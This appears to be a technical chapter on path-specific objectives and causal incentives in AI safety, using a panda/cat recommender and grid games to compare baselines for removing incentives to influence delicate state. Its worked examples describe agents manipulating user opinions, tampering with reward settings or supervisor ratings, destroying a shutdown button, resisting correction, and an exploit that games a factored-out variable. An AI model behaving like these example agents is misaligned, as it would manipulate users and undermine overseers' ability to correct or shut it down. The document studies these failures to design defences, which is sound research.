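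An agent with a path-specific objective acts in a world where nobody has switched anything off. The visitors' opinions still change and still produce clicks, and the agent's score simply leaves those clicks out. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an early version of this idea, which came from Chris Olah. Let $A$ be an action, $B$ the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, and $C$ the outcome. The agent currently picks actions at random from a distribution $d$, and we want to score an alternative distribution $d'$:

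$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(C)\,] \quad\text{with } A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

An action $A$ produces $B$, and a separately drawn action $A'$ produces the outcome together with that $B$. A distribution is optimal if it scores best when it is used as its own reference.

A reader's comment on Taylor's post gives a small example. The agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match. If the agent's objective ignores its influence on the opponent, always picking 0 is not optimal, because the agent would do better with 1 if the opponent's number is going to be 0. The only optimal behaviour is to toss a fair coin, which scores 0.5 under this objective, although the actual reward is 0 every time. A path-specific score can therefore be a poor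 forecast of the reward the agent will get.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this to agents that act over many steps. For an action $A_t$ in a structural causal influence model $\mathcal{M}$, their definition requires three choices: a subgraph $G'$ of the arrows that count, a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, and a default action $\bar a$. The path-specific objective is then

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}$$

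The right-hand side is Pearl's path-specific effect on total utility of taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$, for one setting of the noise. The agent looks for the action that maximizes the average of this effect over the noise. The definition includes $\pi$ because the model can't run until the later decisions have functions. Farquhar and colleagues set $\pi$ to the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

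Everitt and colleagues explained the instrumental control incentive by imagining an agent that chooses one action to determine its influence through a particular variable and another to determine all its other influence. A path-specific objective sets the first action to the default and lets the agent choose only the second.

### Delicate state

The definition works for any subgraph, so a designer still has to choose which arrows to leave out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest looking for the delicate parts of the world, meaning those that are both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (easy to harm by deliberate influence).

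They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the state is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation.
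- The designers may prefer a division of labour, much as we ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

These reasons give different kinds of support. The trading agent's designers can point to a statute, and the designers of a reward program can point to a fact about software. Anyone who cites the division of labour is pointing to a design decision, which they still have to defend.

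Manipulability depends on what counts as deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues count an agent's influence on a state as intentional if the agent has an incentive on that state, so they can apply the concept without looking inside the agent. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that undirected side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful.

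To apply the concept over many steps, they start from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the agent's latest action. They split the state at each step $t$ into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$, which contains everything else. For the recommender, $Z$ would be the visitor's opinions, and $S$ would include which links the visitor has clicked. The action and both parts of the current state can affect both parts of the next state, and the reward can also depend on both parts.

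Leaving $Z$ out of the reward would not remove the incentive to influence it, though it would be simpler than putting the split in the model. The recommender's score already counts only clicks, but the recommender still has an incentive to influence opinions because opinions affect clicks.

### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows what a path-specific objective reduces to in a process of this kind. The decision considered here is the one at step 0, and the policy $\pi$ determines all later ones.

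We first delete every arrow into a later delicate state from an action or a robust state, $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$ and $S_t \to Z_{t+1}$ for every $t \geq 0$. If we deleted only the arrows from actions, the agent could still influence the delicate state through the robust state. We keep every arrow out of the delicate state, including those from one delicate state to the next. No directed path now leads from $A_0$ to any later $Z$, so by the graphical criterion the remaining graph has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state.

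Now apply Pearl's construction to the functions. The function for each later $Z$ takes its inputs along the deleted arrows from the run under the default action. Its only other inputs are the previous delicate state, which also has its default value, and the noise, which is the same in both runs. Every delicate state therefore takes the value it would have had under the default action, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. The remaining functions, including the future policy, work as usual but receive these values. Subtracting the utility of the default run then gives

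$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}(\varepsilon)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Training an agent on this objective is therefore equivalent to ordinary training in a simulator where the delicate state always develops as it would have under the default action. A simulator is usually necessary because experiments alone generally can't measure these effects beyond a single step.

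The part of the proposition about incentives follows almost immediately from deleting the arrows, and it describes the modified graph. Farquhar and colleagues justify using that graph by arguing that incentives belong to the model in which the agent is optimal, and an agent trained this way is optimal in the modified model. All the causal links those arrows represent still exist in the real world. Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, distinguishes the two by calling the modified model a "planning world", in which the agent works out its action before carrying it out in the real one. He also prefers to say that such constructions *suppress* an incentive. Slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, summarise the resulting attitude to the delicate state as "Don't try to change", as opposed to trying to avoid change.

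The same reasoning covers several earlier designs. One learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it, and uses the frozen copy to reward the agent. This holds the preferences at their starting value. *MONA* (2025) used the graphical criterion to show that its agents have no control incentive on states beyond the current step.

### The panda calculation completed

Let the visitor's opinion of pandas be the delicate state and the cat plan be the default action. The cat plan doesn't change that opinion, so this choice holds it at its original value. Both plans now have a path-specific score.

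| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks with opinion held at its value under cats | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Pandas | 2.0 | 0.66 | −0.31 |

The recommender shows cats. The last two columns differ by 0.97 in both rows, the constant that the proposition lets us ignore. The −0.31 is the figure we found earlier for the routes that bypass opinion. Switching to the new objective loses more than half of the clicks.

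Armstrong and Gorman describe an earlier proposal of this kind, in which Carey and colleagues suggested choosing posts based on what users would have clicked if their opinions had not changed.

The recommender still responds to visitors' opinions. In the earlier variant where a friend's video makes one visitor in ten fond of pandas, the objective counts all those visitors' later clicks, though the recommender still shows cats. Once the video has this effect on more than about 23% of visitors, pandas score higher than cats and the recommender switches. Few people would object, because it is then following a taste it did nothing to create.

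The calculation depends on two inputs that the mathematics doesn't supply, the default plan and the choice of delicate state. If the default were the panda plan, the objective would hold opinion at its value under pandas, and pandas would win by 2.0 to 0.97. If the designer put the first click in the delicate state instead of the opinion, pandas would win by 2.5 to 0.97. Proposition 1 is true in all of these cases, but in the last one it guarantees only that the recommender has no incentive to influence the first click, when the concern was its influence on opinion.

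### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late and gets a small reward. The short path is quicker, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
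| Take the long path | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The delicate state is the person's position, which the objective holds fixed at its value at the time of each decision. To evaluate the agents, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a "true" score that included a penalty of 11 for barging, which was left out of every agent's training. They concede that a designer could put the penalty in the reward in a game this simple, but the game stands in for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

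| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with position held fixed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | takes the long path, or the short path if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent's calculation holds the person's position fixed on the path, so barging achieves nothing because the person is still in the way afterwards. The agent values the short path at 0 and the long path at 1. The standard agent's value of 10 becomes −1 after the penalty.

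The agent in the last row takes a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When the agent next chooses an action, the person's current position is "in the river", and the objective holds that position fixed. The short path is open and worth 10, so the agent takes it. Dividing the gap between 1.43 and 0.9 by the penalty of 11 gives an estimate of about one such accident in every twenty games.

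Farquhar and colleagues say that in many cases this is the behaviour we want. The long path wouldn't get the person out of the water, and an agent that took it regardless would earn about 1 per game and have a true score of only about 0.5. Two concerns remain. If the game had an action for pulling the person out, the path-specific agent would gain nothing from using it, because its objective ignores any change it makes to the person's position. The clumsy agent also earns more than the careful one, 1.43 against 1. Someone who trained several agents this way and kept the one with the highest actual reward would be selecting for clumsiness, even though none of the agents had an incentive to push anyone.

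Getting an agent to respond to a delicate state without trying to influence it is harder than it looks in the game. A comment on Taylor's post describes a case where the earlier formula fails. The agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed and a staple is worth 1 if it isn't. An agent that follows the coin earns 1.5 on average, and one that always makes paperclips earns 1. But the formula draws the button's state afresh, independently of the coin the agent saw. It therefore scores following the coin at 0.75 and always making paperclips at 1, so the agent always makes paperclips. A nested counterfactual uses the same noise in both runs, so if the coin landed heads in reality, it also landed heads in the default run. Following the coin then scores 1.5,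 and the agent does so.

### Blocking one arrow or fixing a whole variable

Fixing a variable gives the same constant to every function that depends on it, while blocking an arrow changes only what one function receives. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, treat fixing a variable as the special case in which every arrow out of it carries the same value. An intervention on arrows can also send different values along different arrows from the same variable. For example, if smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine, someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would count as a non-smoker for heart disease and as a smoker for every other effect. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also define interventions on whole paths, which are more general still.

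Some influences can only be removed by blocking an arrow. For example, a direct arrow from gender to hiring has no variable along it to hold fixed. Pearl observes that a law against asking applicants their gender can block this arrow if employers have no other way to tell, while gender may still affect hiring through qualifications.

The difference matters because blocking too few arrows leaves an incentive in place. In the panda diagram, two arrows lead into opinion, one from the plan and one from the first click. Suppose the designer blocks only the arrow from the first click. The function for opinion then takes the first click as it would have been under cats, but still takes the plan to be pandas. Everyone who clicks a panda would also have clicked a cat, so these people all become fond of pandas as before, and the panda plan scores 2.0.

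Arrows out of opinion raise the same problem. The diagram has only one, to total clicks, and blocking it gives the same 0.66 as before. But suppose visitors who grow fond of pandas come back the next day and click one more link, which also counts towards the score. This adds an arrow from opinion to tomorrow's clicks. If the designer blocks only the arrow to today's clicks, the panda plan scores $0.66 + 0.4 = 1.06$, which beats the cats' 0.97, and the recommender goes back to changing opinions. Proposition 1 avoids both mistakes by cutting off the delicate state from everything the agent can affect.

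Cutting off a causal path completely can also remove influence that the designer wanted. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives on two signalling games. In one, a defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and an attacker sees only whether the defender holds its ground or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is holding its ground if strong and retreating if weak. An honest defender averages 2.8 points, because the attacker attacks whenever it retreats. A defender that always holds its ground averages 2.9 by passing as strong when it is weak. Sahbane and colleagues blocked the arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's decision. The defender could then gain only the 1 point for suiting its type, and it learned the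 honest policy.

In the other game, the signaller sees a number and sends a message to a player who has to bet on it. The signaller gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. With the arrow from the message to the bet blocked, the signaller's choice had no effect on its score, so it learned nothing. A rival method, which rejects any candidate policy that fails a check for deception, found the best honest policy in both games. It had to test every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small. Unlike the rival method, the path-specific objective could not distinguish true messages from false ones, because both influence the bet along the same arrow.

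## Choosing the value at which a variable is held

Holding a visitor's opinion fixed when computing the score requires choosing a value for that opinion. It could be the opinion the visitor arrived with, the one they would have had after seeing a cat, or the one they would have had if they had never opened the site. The default that supplies the value is called the *baseline*. The panda calculation used the cat plan as its baseline. Using the arrival opinion would have given the same answer there, but in most situations the options give different answers.

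### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways of choosing the value. A *fixed-state baseline* uses the variable's value at some recorded moment, such as the moment of the decision. A *state-rule baseline* starts from that value and updates it by a rule for how the variable usually develops. A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to the variable if a trusted default policy $\bar\pi$ made the decisions.

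To see how much this can matter, suppose videos from friends make three in ten visitors fond of pandas after the first link, whatever that link showed. The cat plan still averages 0.97 clicks. In the table, $z_t$ is the delicate state at the time of the decision, $s_t$ is the rest of the state, and the held value applies $n$ steps later.

| Baseline | Held value | Clicks credited to the panda plan | Plan chosen |
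|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | $z_t$ | 0.66 | cats |
| State rule | a draw from $\hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | 1.06 | pandas |
| Policy, with cats as default | a draw from $p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | 1.06 | pandas |
| None (ordinary training) | a draw from $p_{\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy | 2.0 | pandas |

With the fixed-state baseline, the recommender treats every visitor as having the ordinary opinion of pandas, including those who have just seen a friend's video. With the state rule or the policy baseline, it takes the new taste into account. A designer who thinks recommenders should follow tastes that people pick up elsewhere will want one of these two. The causal graph does not show whether that designer is right.

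Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, provided the designer can simulate the whole system. They suggest the state rule for designers who know only how the variable tends to develop, and the fixed state for those who can record a starting value and expect it to change little.

When a state is held fixed, the designer must still choose when to record its value. The agent in the barging game used the person's position at each decision, so it took the short path once the person was in the river. If it had used the position at the start of the game, it would have taken the long path regardless. Recording the value again at each decision lets the agent respond to changes, but these include changes the agent caused. If a recommender changes a visitor's opinion on Monday, it takes the changed opinion as given on Tuesday.

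### Keeping the value independent of the action

Whichever baseline a designer picks, the held value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. If the designer measures opinions with a questionnaire that appears after the first link, visitors who have just clicked a panda say they like pandas. The score then counts their later clicks, and the panda plan gets 2.0 again. The questionnaire restores a path from the plan through opinion to the score, and so restores the control incentive. Ordinary training, in the last row of the table, is the extreme case because its "default" is the agent's own behaviour.

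Farquhar and colleagues add that the value should not depend on the agent's current policy either. Otherwise the target changes with the policy during training, and the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply.

### A default that shows pandas

A held value can meet both conditions and still be a bad one, as when the panda plan is the default in the original model, without the videos. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) draws this kind of calculation as a *twin network*, two copies of the causal graph with the same noise terms. One copy contains the plan under consideration and the other contains the default plan. The score uses the visitor's opinion from the default copy and everything else from the other copy.

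Because the copies share their noise, the same visitor appears in both. A visitor whose first random number is below 0.4 clicks the first panda in both copies, so they are fond of pandas in the default copy, and the panda plan gets credit for all five clicks. The plan scores $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$. The cat plan still scores 0.97, since a fondness for pandas doesn't affect clicks on cats, so the recommender shows pandas. It has no control incentive on opinion, because its choice cannot change anything in the default copy. But it behaves exactly like a recommender that has one, and its visitors' opinions change just as much.

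The panda plan would still beat the cat plan if the two copies had separate noise. In the default copy, a random 40% of visitors would then be fond of pandas, including many who would never have clicked the first panda, and the panda plan would score 1.20.

A default like this could easily arise in practice, because the obvious choice for a company is the system it already runs. If that system shows pandas to a randomly chosen quarter of visitors, the panda plan scores

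$$0.75 \times 0.66 + 0.25 \times 2.0 \approx 0.99$$

and the new recommender shows pandas to everybody. Any default that shows pandas more than about 23% of the time has this effect, so tossing a coin between the two plans, which sounds neutral, is a worse default than the company's old system.

Farquhar and colleagues ask for a "trustworthy" default policy. To decide whether a default is trustworthy in this example, the designer has to judge its effect on opinions, which is close to the judgement that path-specific objectives were supposed to avoid. But this judgement is easier, because the designer only needs to find one acceptable course of events and doesn't have to rank every set of opinions that visitors might end up with.

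### Taking the default from the agent's own behaviour

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor's proposal, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, needs no outside default. In the notation used earlier, it scores a distribution over actions $d'$ with the ignored variable set by another distribution $d$, and $d$ is optimal if it is its own best reply:

$$d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$$

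A solution always exists when there are finitely many actions. For a given $d$, the score is an average over the actions that $d'$ might pick, so some distribution maximises it, and any mixture of two maximisers is also a maximiser. The score also varies continuously with $d$, so if a sequence of distributions and their maximisers both converge, the limit of the maximisers is a maximiser for the limit of the distributions. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some $d$ is therefore among its own maximisers. The same theorem shows that games have Nash equilibria, and Taylor notes that a program for finding equilibria can also find $d$.

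This condition explains why a fair coin toss is the only solution to the earlier game with the copying opponent. If $d$ picks 1 with probability $q$, the opponent's number is 1 with probability $q$, so picking 0 scores $q$ and picking 1 scores $1 - q$. The agent will mix the two only if they score the same, which requires $q = 0.5$.

Taylor's own example involves a shutdown button. The agent gets a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and gets points for shutting down if somebody does.

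| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make ten paperclips | yes, by people | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | no | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and earns 9. An agent that ignores its effect on the button has no reason to destroy it, because another action scores higher whether or not the button is pressed. But no single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, so it would do better to shut down. The solution is to do each half the time, which scores 5. The agent actually earns nothing, because it shuts down when nobody wants it to and makes paperclips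 when somebody wants it to shut down.

The panda example shows a different weakness, that there can be several solutions. If the recommender always shows cats, nobody becomes fond of pandas, so pandas score 0.66 and cats remain the best reply. If it always shows pandas, 40% of visitors are fond of them, so pandas score 1.20 and are also the best reply. Showing pandas about 58% of the time is a third solution, because the plans then tie. A recommender that always shows pandas satisfies the definition because it treats the fondness it has created as fixed. Kakutani's theorem doesn't determine which solution to choose, so the result may depend on how the recommender behaved when training began.

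The pandas score 1.20 rather than 2.0 because Taylor's formula draws a new value for the ignored variable instead of following one visitor through both plans. This also causes the failure in the example with the coin, the paperclip and the staple, where the agent ignores a coin from which it could learn whether somebody is about to press the button. A designer would presumably want an agent to notice people walking towards its shutdown button and tidy up its work, without trying to stop them.

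### Armstrong's alternative

Stuart Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* also uses two distributions over actions, but doesn't require them to match. The agent optimises one, while the other, which the designer specifies in advance, supplies the probabilities for the ignored variable. In the recommender example, this removes the dependence on where training began, because the designer decides how often the recommender shows pandas under the second distribution.

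One objection in the comments on the post is that the second distribution may describe behaviour very unlike the agent's own. If it consists of random actions, which would give nobody a reason to press a shutdown button, the agent is confident that nobody will press it and doesn't watch the button. One suggested fix is to take the agent's past actions into account and treat only the current action as random. An agent that has already done something alarming would then start watching the button. But it might prefer to rewrite itself so that its current estimate of the button being pressed never changes, because it regards the button's state as independent of that estimate.

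A comment from three years later describes an exploit called an "infinite improbability drive". The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. The formula takes the probability of a press from the second distribution, so the arrangement doesn't change it. But *given* that the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the agent treats a one-in-a-million prize as certain in that case. The exploit works because the formula conditions on the button's state. It fails if the formula *sets* the button's state by an intervention, as Taylor's does, because setting the button to "unpressed" gives no evidence about the lottery.

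### The baselines implicit in earlier designs

Several older methods keep an agent from profiting from its influence on something, but have no explicit baseline. Farquhar and colleagues worked out which baseline each one uses.

| Design | What it holds fixed | At what value |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | the user's preferences | a copy made at the start |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | the function that calculates the reward | the function in use when the agent decides |
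| Counterfactual reward | the function that calculates the reward | what it would have become under a safe default policy |
| Decoupled approval | the process that produces ratings | its state after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | the users | the state in which other learners left them |

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the two designs that hold a reward function fixed. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Two settings, stored on squares of the grid, determine what each object is worth. At first, they wrongly reward rocks. Visiting the user corrects them to reward diamonds, but the agent can also change them itself by standing on their squares. A standard agent changes the settings so that both objects earn reward, and collects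 both.

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges all future states by the settings in force when it decides, so it has no incentive to give itself generous ones. But if it foresees that its later actions will follow the later settings, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because after a correction it would spend its time on diamonds, which are worthless by the current settings. If it instead plans as though the current settings will govern all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user, and after a correction it collects diamonds as intended. Both versions hold the reward function at its current value when they score a state, but only the second also ignores the path from the reward function through the agent's later actions. The first version protects the reward function from accidents, the second lets the user change it, and Everitt and colleagues recommend neither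 for every case.

Counterfactual reward uses a policy baseline. Suppose the default policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the settings can predict that the user would then reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. This agent plans for the correction without resisting it, whereas an agent that optimises the current reward function either resists the correction or ignores it. The counterfactual agent can still gain from finding out more about what the settings would have been, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might even forcefully interrogate the user. The method also requires that the user update the settings by the same process in the real and hypothetical worlds.

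### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues consider an agent that learns from a supervisor's ratings of its actions and can tamper with those ratings. Each rating reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

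Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating, which the supervisor rates 0. In ordinary training the agent receives a rating for the action it carries out, so it gets 10 for pressing the button and 1 for working, and learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent draws two actions independently, one to carry out and one to ask the supervisor about, and let $p$ be the probability that it carries out the button press. A query about working gets $1 + 10p$ on average and a query about the button gets $10p$, so working is rated 1 higher for any value of $p$.

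The proof generalises this. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. In the *policy gradient* method, the agent changes its parameters $\theta$ so as to make each action more likely in proportion to its rating. The expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

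The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the query independently of the tampering action. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to one. Tampering therefore has, on average, no effect on what the agent learns.

This baseline depends on the agent's current policy, which Farquhar and colleagues advise against, but it is harmless here because the added amount is the same for every query and cancels out. If pressing the button added 10 only to ratings of *pressing the button*, the average ratings would be $10p$ for pressing it and 1 for working, where $p$ is the probability that the agent presses it. An agent that pressed the button more than one time in ten would then learn to press it every time, much as a recommender that always shows pandas has reason to continue. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break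 their assumption. They add that some assumption is unavoidable, since no agent could learn from ratings that tampering had replaced with a constant. In their experiments in a 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents did not and still performed the task well.

### Context swapping

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, train $N$ learners in $N$ copies of an environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner changes its users, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

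They tested context swapping on a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The designers want an agent that considers only the present round, so it should never cooperate. Simple learners passed this test. But learners often cooperated under *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple learners, except in a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where it remained as high as 20%.

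Farquhar and colleagues identify two defects in context swapping as a baseline. First, a learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so the method weakens the control incentive without removing it. Second, the environments drift apart, so after a few hundred steps the users a recommender meets in the next environment may be nothing like what its own users would have been under any default. In the prisoner's dilemma, this drift hardly matters because an environment consists only of the last move.

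### The content-recommendation experiment

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site, which Farquhar and colleagues used to compare all three baselines with context swapping. The site has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender, a small neural network, picks an article based on the user's type. Users who click become more loyal, so their type visits more often. Whether or not they click, the simulator adds 0.003 to users' interest in the type of article they were shown, then rescales all their interests.

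Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the grounds that a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, with population-based training every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The held interests entered through the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The four ways of calculating that score were:

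- **No intervention:** the users' actual interests.
- **Fixed state:** their interests at the start.
- **State rule:** their interests if each type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.
- **Policy baseline:** their interests in a simulation where a recommender picks articles at random.

Compared with no intervention, all three baselines reduced the drift in interests by the end of training. The reductions were similar, though the policy baseline's was slightly larger. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and loyalty changed about as much as it did without intervention, as intended. Each baseline added less than 15% to the training time.

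Context swapping seemed effective at first, but only because changing environments at every step slowed learning. Later, it made the recommenders more accurate and produced more drift. Krueger and colleagues had also found that context swapping made no significant difference to drift under population-based training on their site. They thought it was unsuitable there because the best recommendations may differ between environments that have drifted apart.

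The three baselines gave similar results, which is encouraging for designers who cannot simulate a full default policy. However, none of the three took its values from a recommender that pushes particular topics, so the experiment did not test anything like the panda default. Even the random policy is safer on this site than in the panda example, because one article changes a user's interests very little, whereas one panda click fixes a visitor's opinion permanently.

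Some drift remained under every baseline. Even recommenders that picked every article at random caused some, because the simulated users grow more interested in anything they see. Their interests drift faster when they see the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the topics they already like.

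## Ignoring a variable is different from leaving it unchanged

The recommenders that chose articles at random on the simulated news site changed their users' interests, although they gained nothing by it. So an agent that ignores a variable may still change it as a side effect. An agent may instead try to keep the variable as it is, which is different from ignoring it.

In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He gains from his influence on the insurance payment and intends to bring it about, while the loss of the car is a side effect. If Bob had to pay for the car, he would have a reason to tow it away first, and he would then be trying to keep it unchanged. Telling him to treat the insurance payment as beyond his influence would prevent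 the fire, but telling him to treat the car that way would make no difference, because his plan doesn't rely on influencing the car.

### Intent

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Bob intends to get the insurance money because he would not burn the garage if the money were coming regardless. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

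To state this exactly, let $a$ be the agent's action and let $REF$ be a set of alternatives to it. The agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set $\mathbf{Z}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{a}\,] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in REF}\; \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{a',\,\mathbf{Z}_{a}}\,]$$

and no proper subset of $\mathbf{Z}$ satisfies the inequality. The right-hand side is a nested counterfactual, the utility of an alternative action when the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ take the values that $a$ would have given them.

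The definition uses sets because agents can have several reasons for an action. Suppose a man plants a bomb at a table where two of his relatives are having lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both were certain to die anyway, so he intends both deaths. The definition requires the smallest such set, which excludes side effects such as the broken table.

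If cats are the only alternative and we fix each visitor's opinion at its value under the panda plan, cats still get 0.97 clicks, because people who are fond of pandas are no keener on cats. By this definition, the recommender intends to get clicks but does not intend to change opinions. Suppose we add the alternative of showing one cat and then four pandas. With opinions fixed as before, that plan gets slightly more than 2.0 clicks, since the 40% of visitors who are fond of pandas click everything and a few others click the cat. The recommender now does intend to change opinions, although it behaves as before and we have only added an alternative.

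Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. They suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what others expect, or with what morality requires, and they concede that people may disagree about the right model.

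The choice of variables also affects which outcomes an agent counts as intending. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend to kill him. Modellers who disagree about how finely to divide a recommender's effects on its users could disagree about the recommender's intentions in the same way.

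Carey calls Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concept *additive* intent, because it gives the alternative action the benefit of the outcome. He adds a *subtractive* version, in which an agent intends an outcome if, without it, the chosen action would do no better than the alternative. Without its influence on opinion, the panda plan gets 0.66 clicks, fewer than the cats' 0.97, so the agent has subtractive intent to change opinions even when cats are the only alternative.

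Subtractive intent resembles the instrumental control incentive but fits ordinary usage better in two of the earlier examples. The recommender has a control incentive on the first click, even though influencing that click loses it clicks. It has no subtractive intent to affect the first click, because the panda plan would get 2.5 if that click happened as it does under the cat plan. In the example where a liking for pandas and knowledge of the site's panda posts were each enough to keep visitors clicking, the recommender had no control incentive on either one alone. But the panda plan falls below the cat plan only if we remove both effects. The two therefore form a smallest set, and the recommender intends each of them.

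Both versions of intent have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, a path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Blocking every such path through a delicate state therefore removes both intent and the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, and they distinguish it from an agent that tries not to influence the state or tries to keep it constant.

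Unlike a control incentive, intent depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, a recommender whose model of its visitors does not include changes of opinion cannot intend to cause them, however much it would gain from them.

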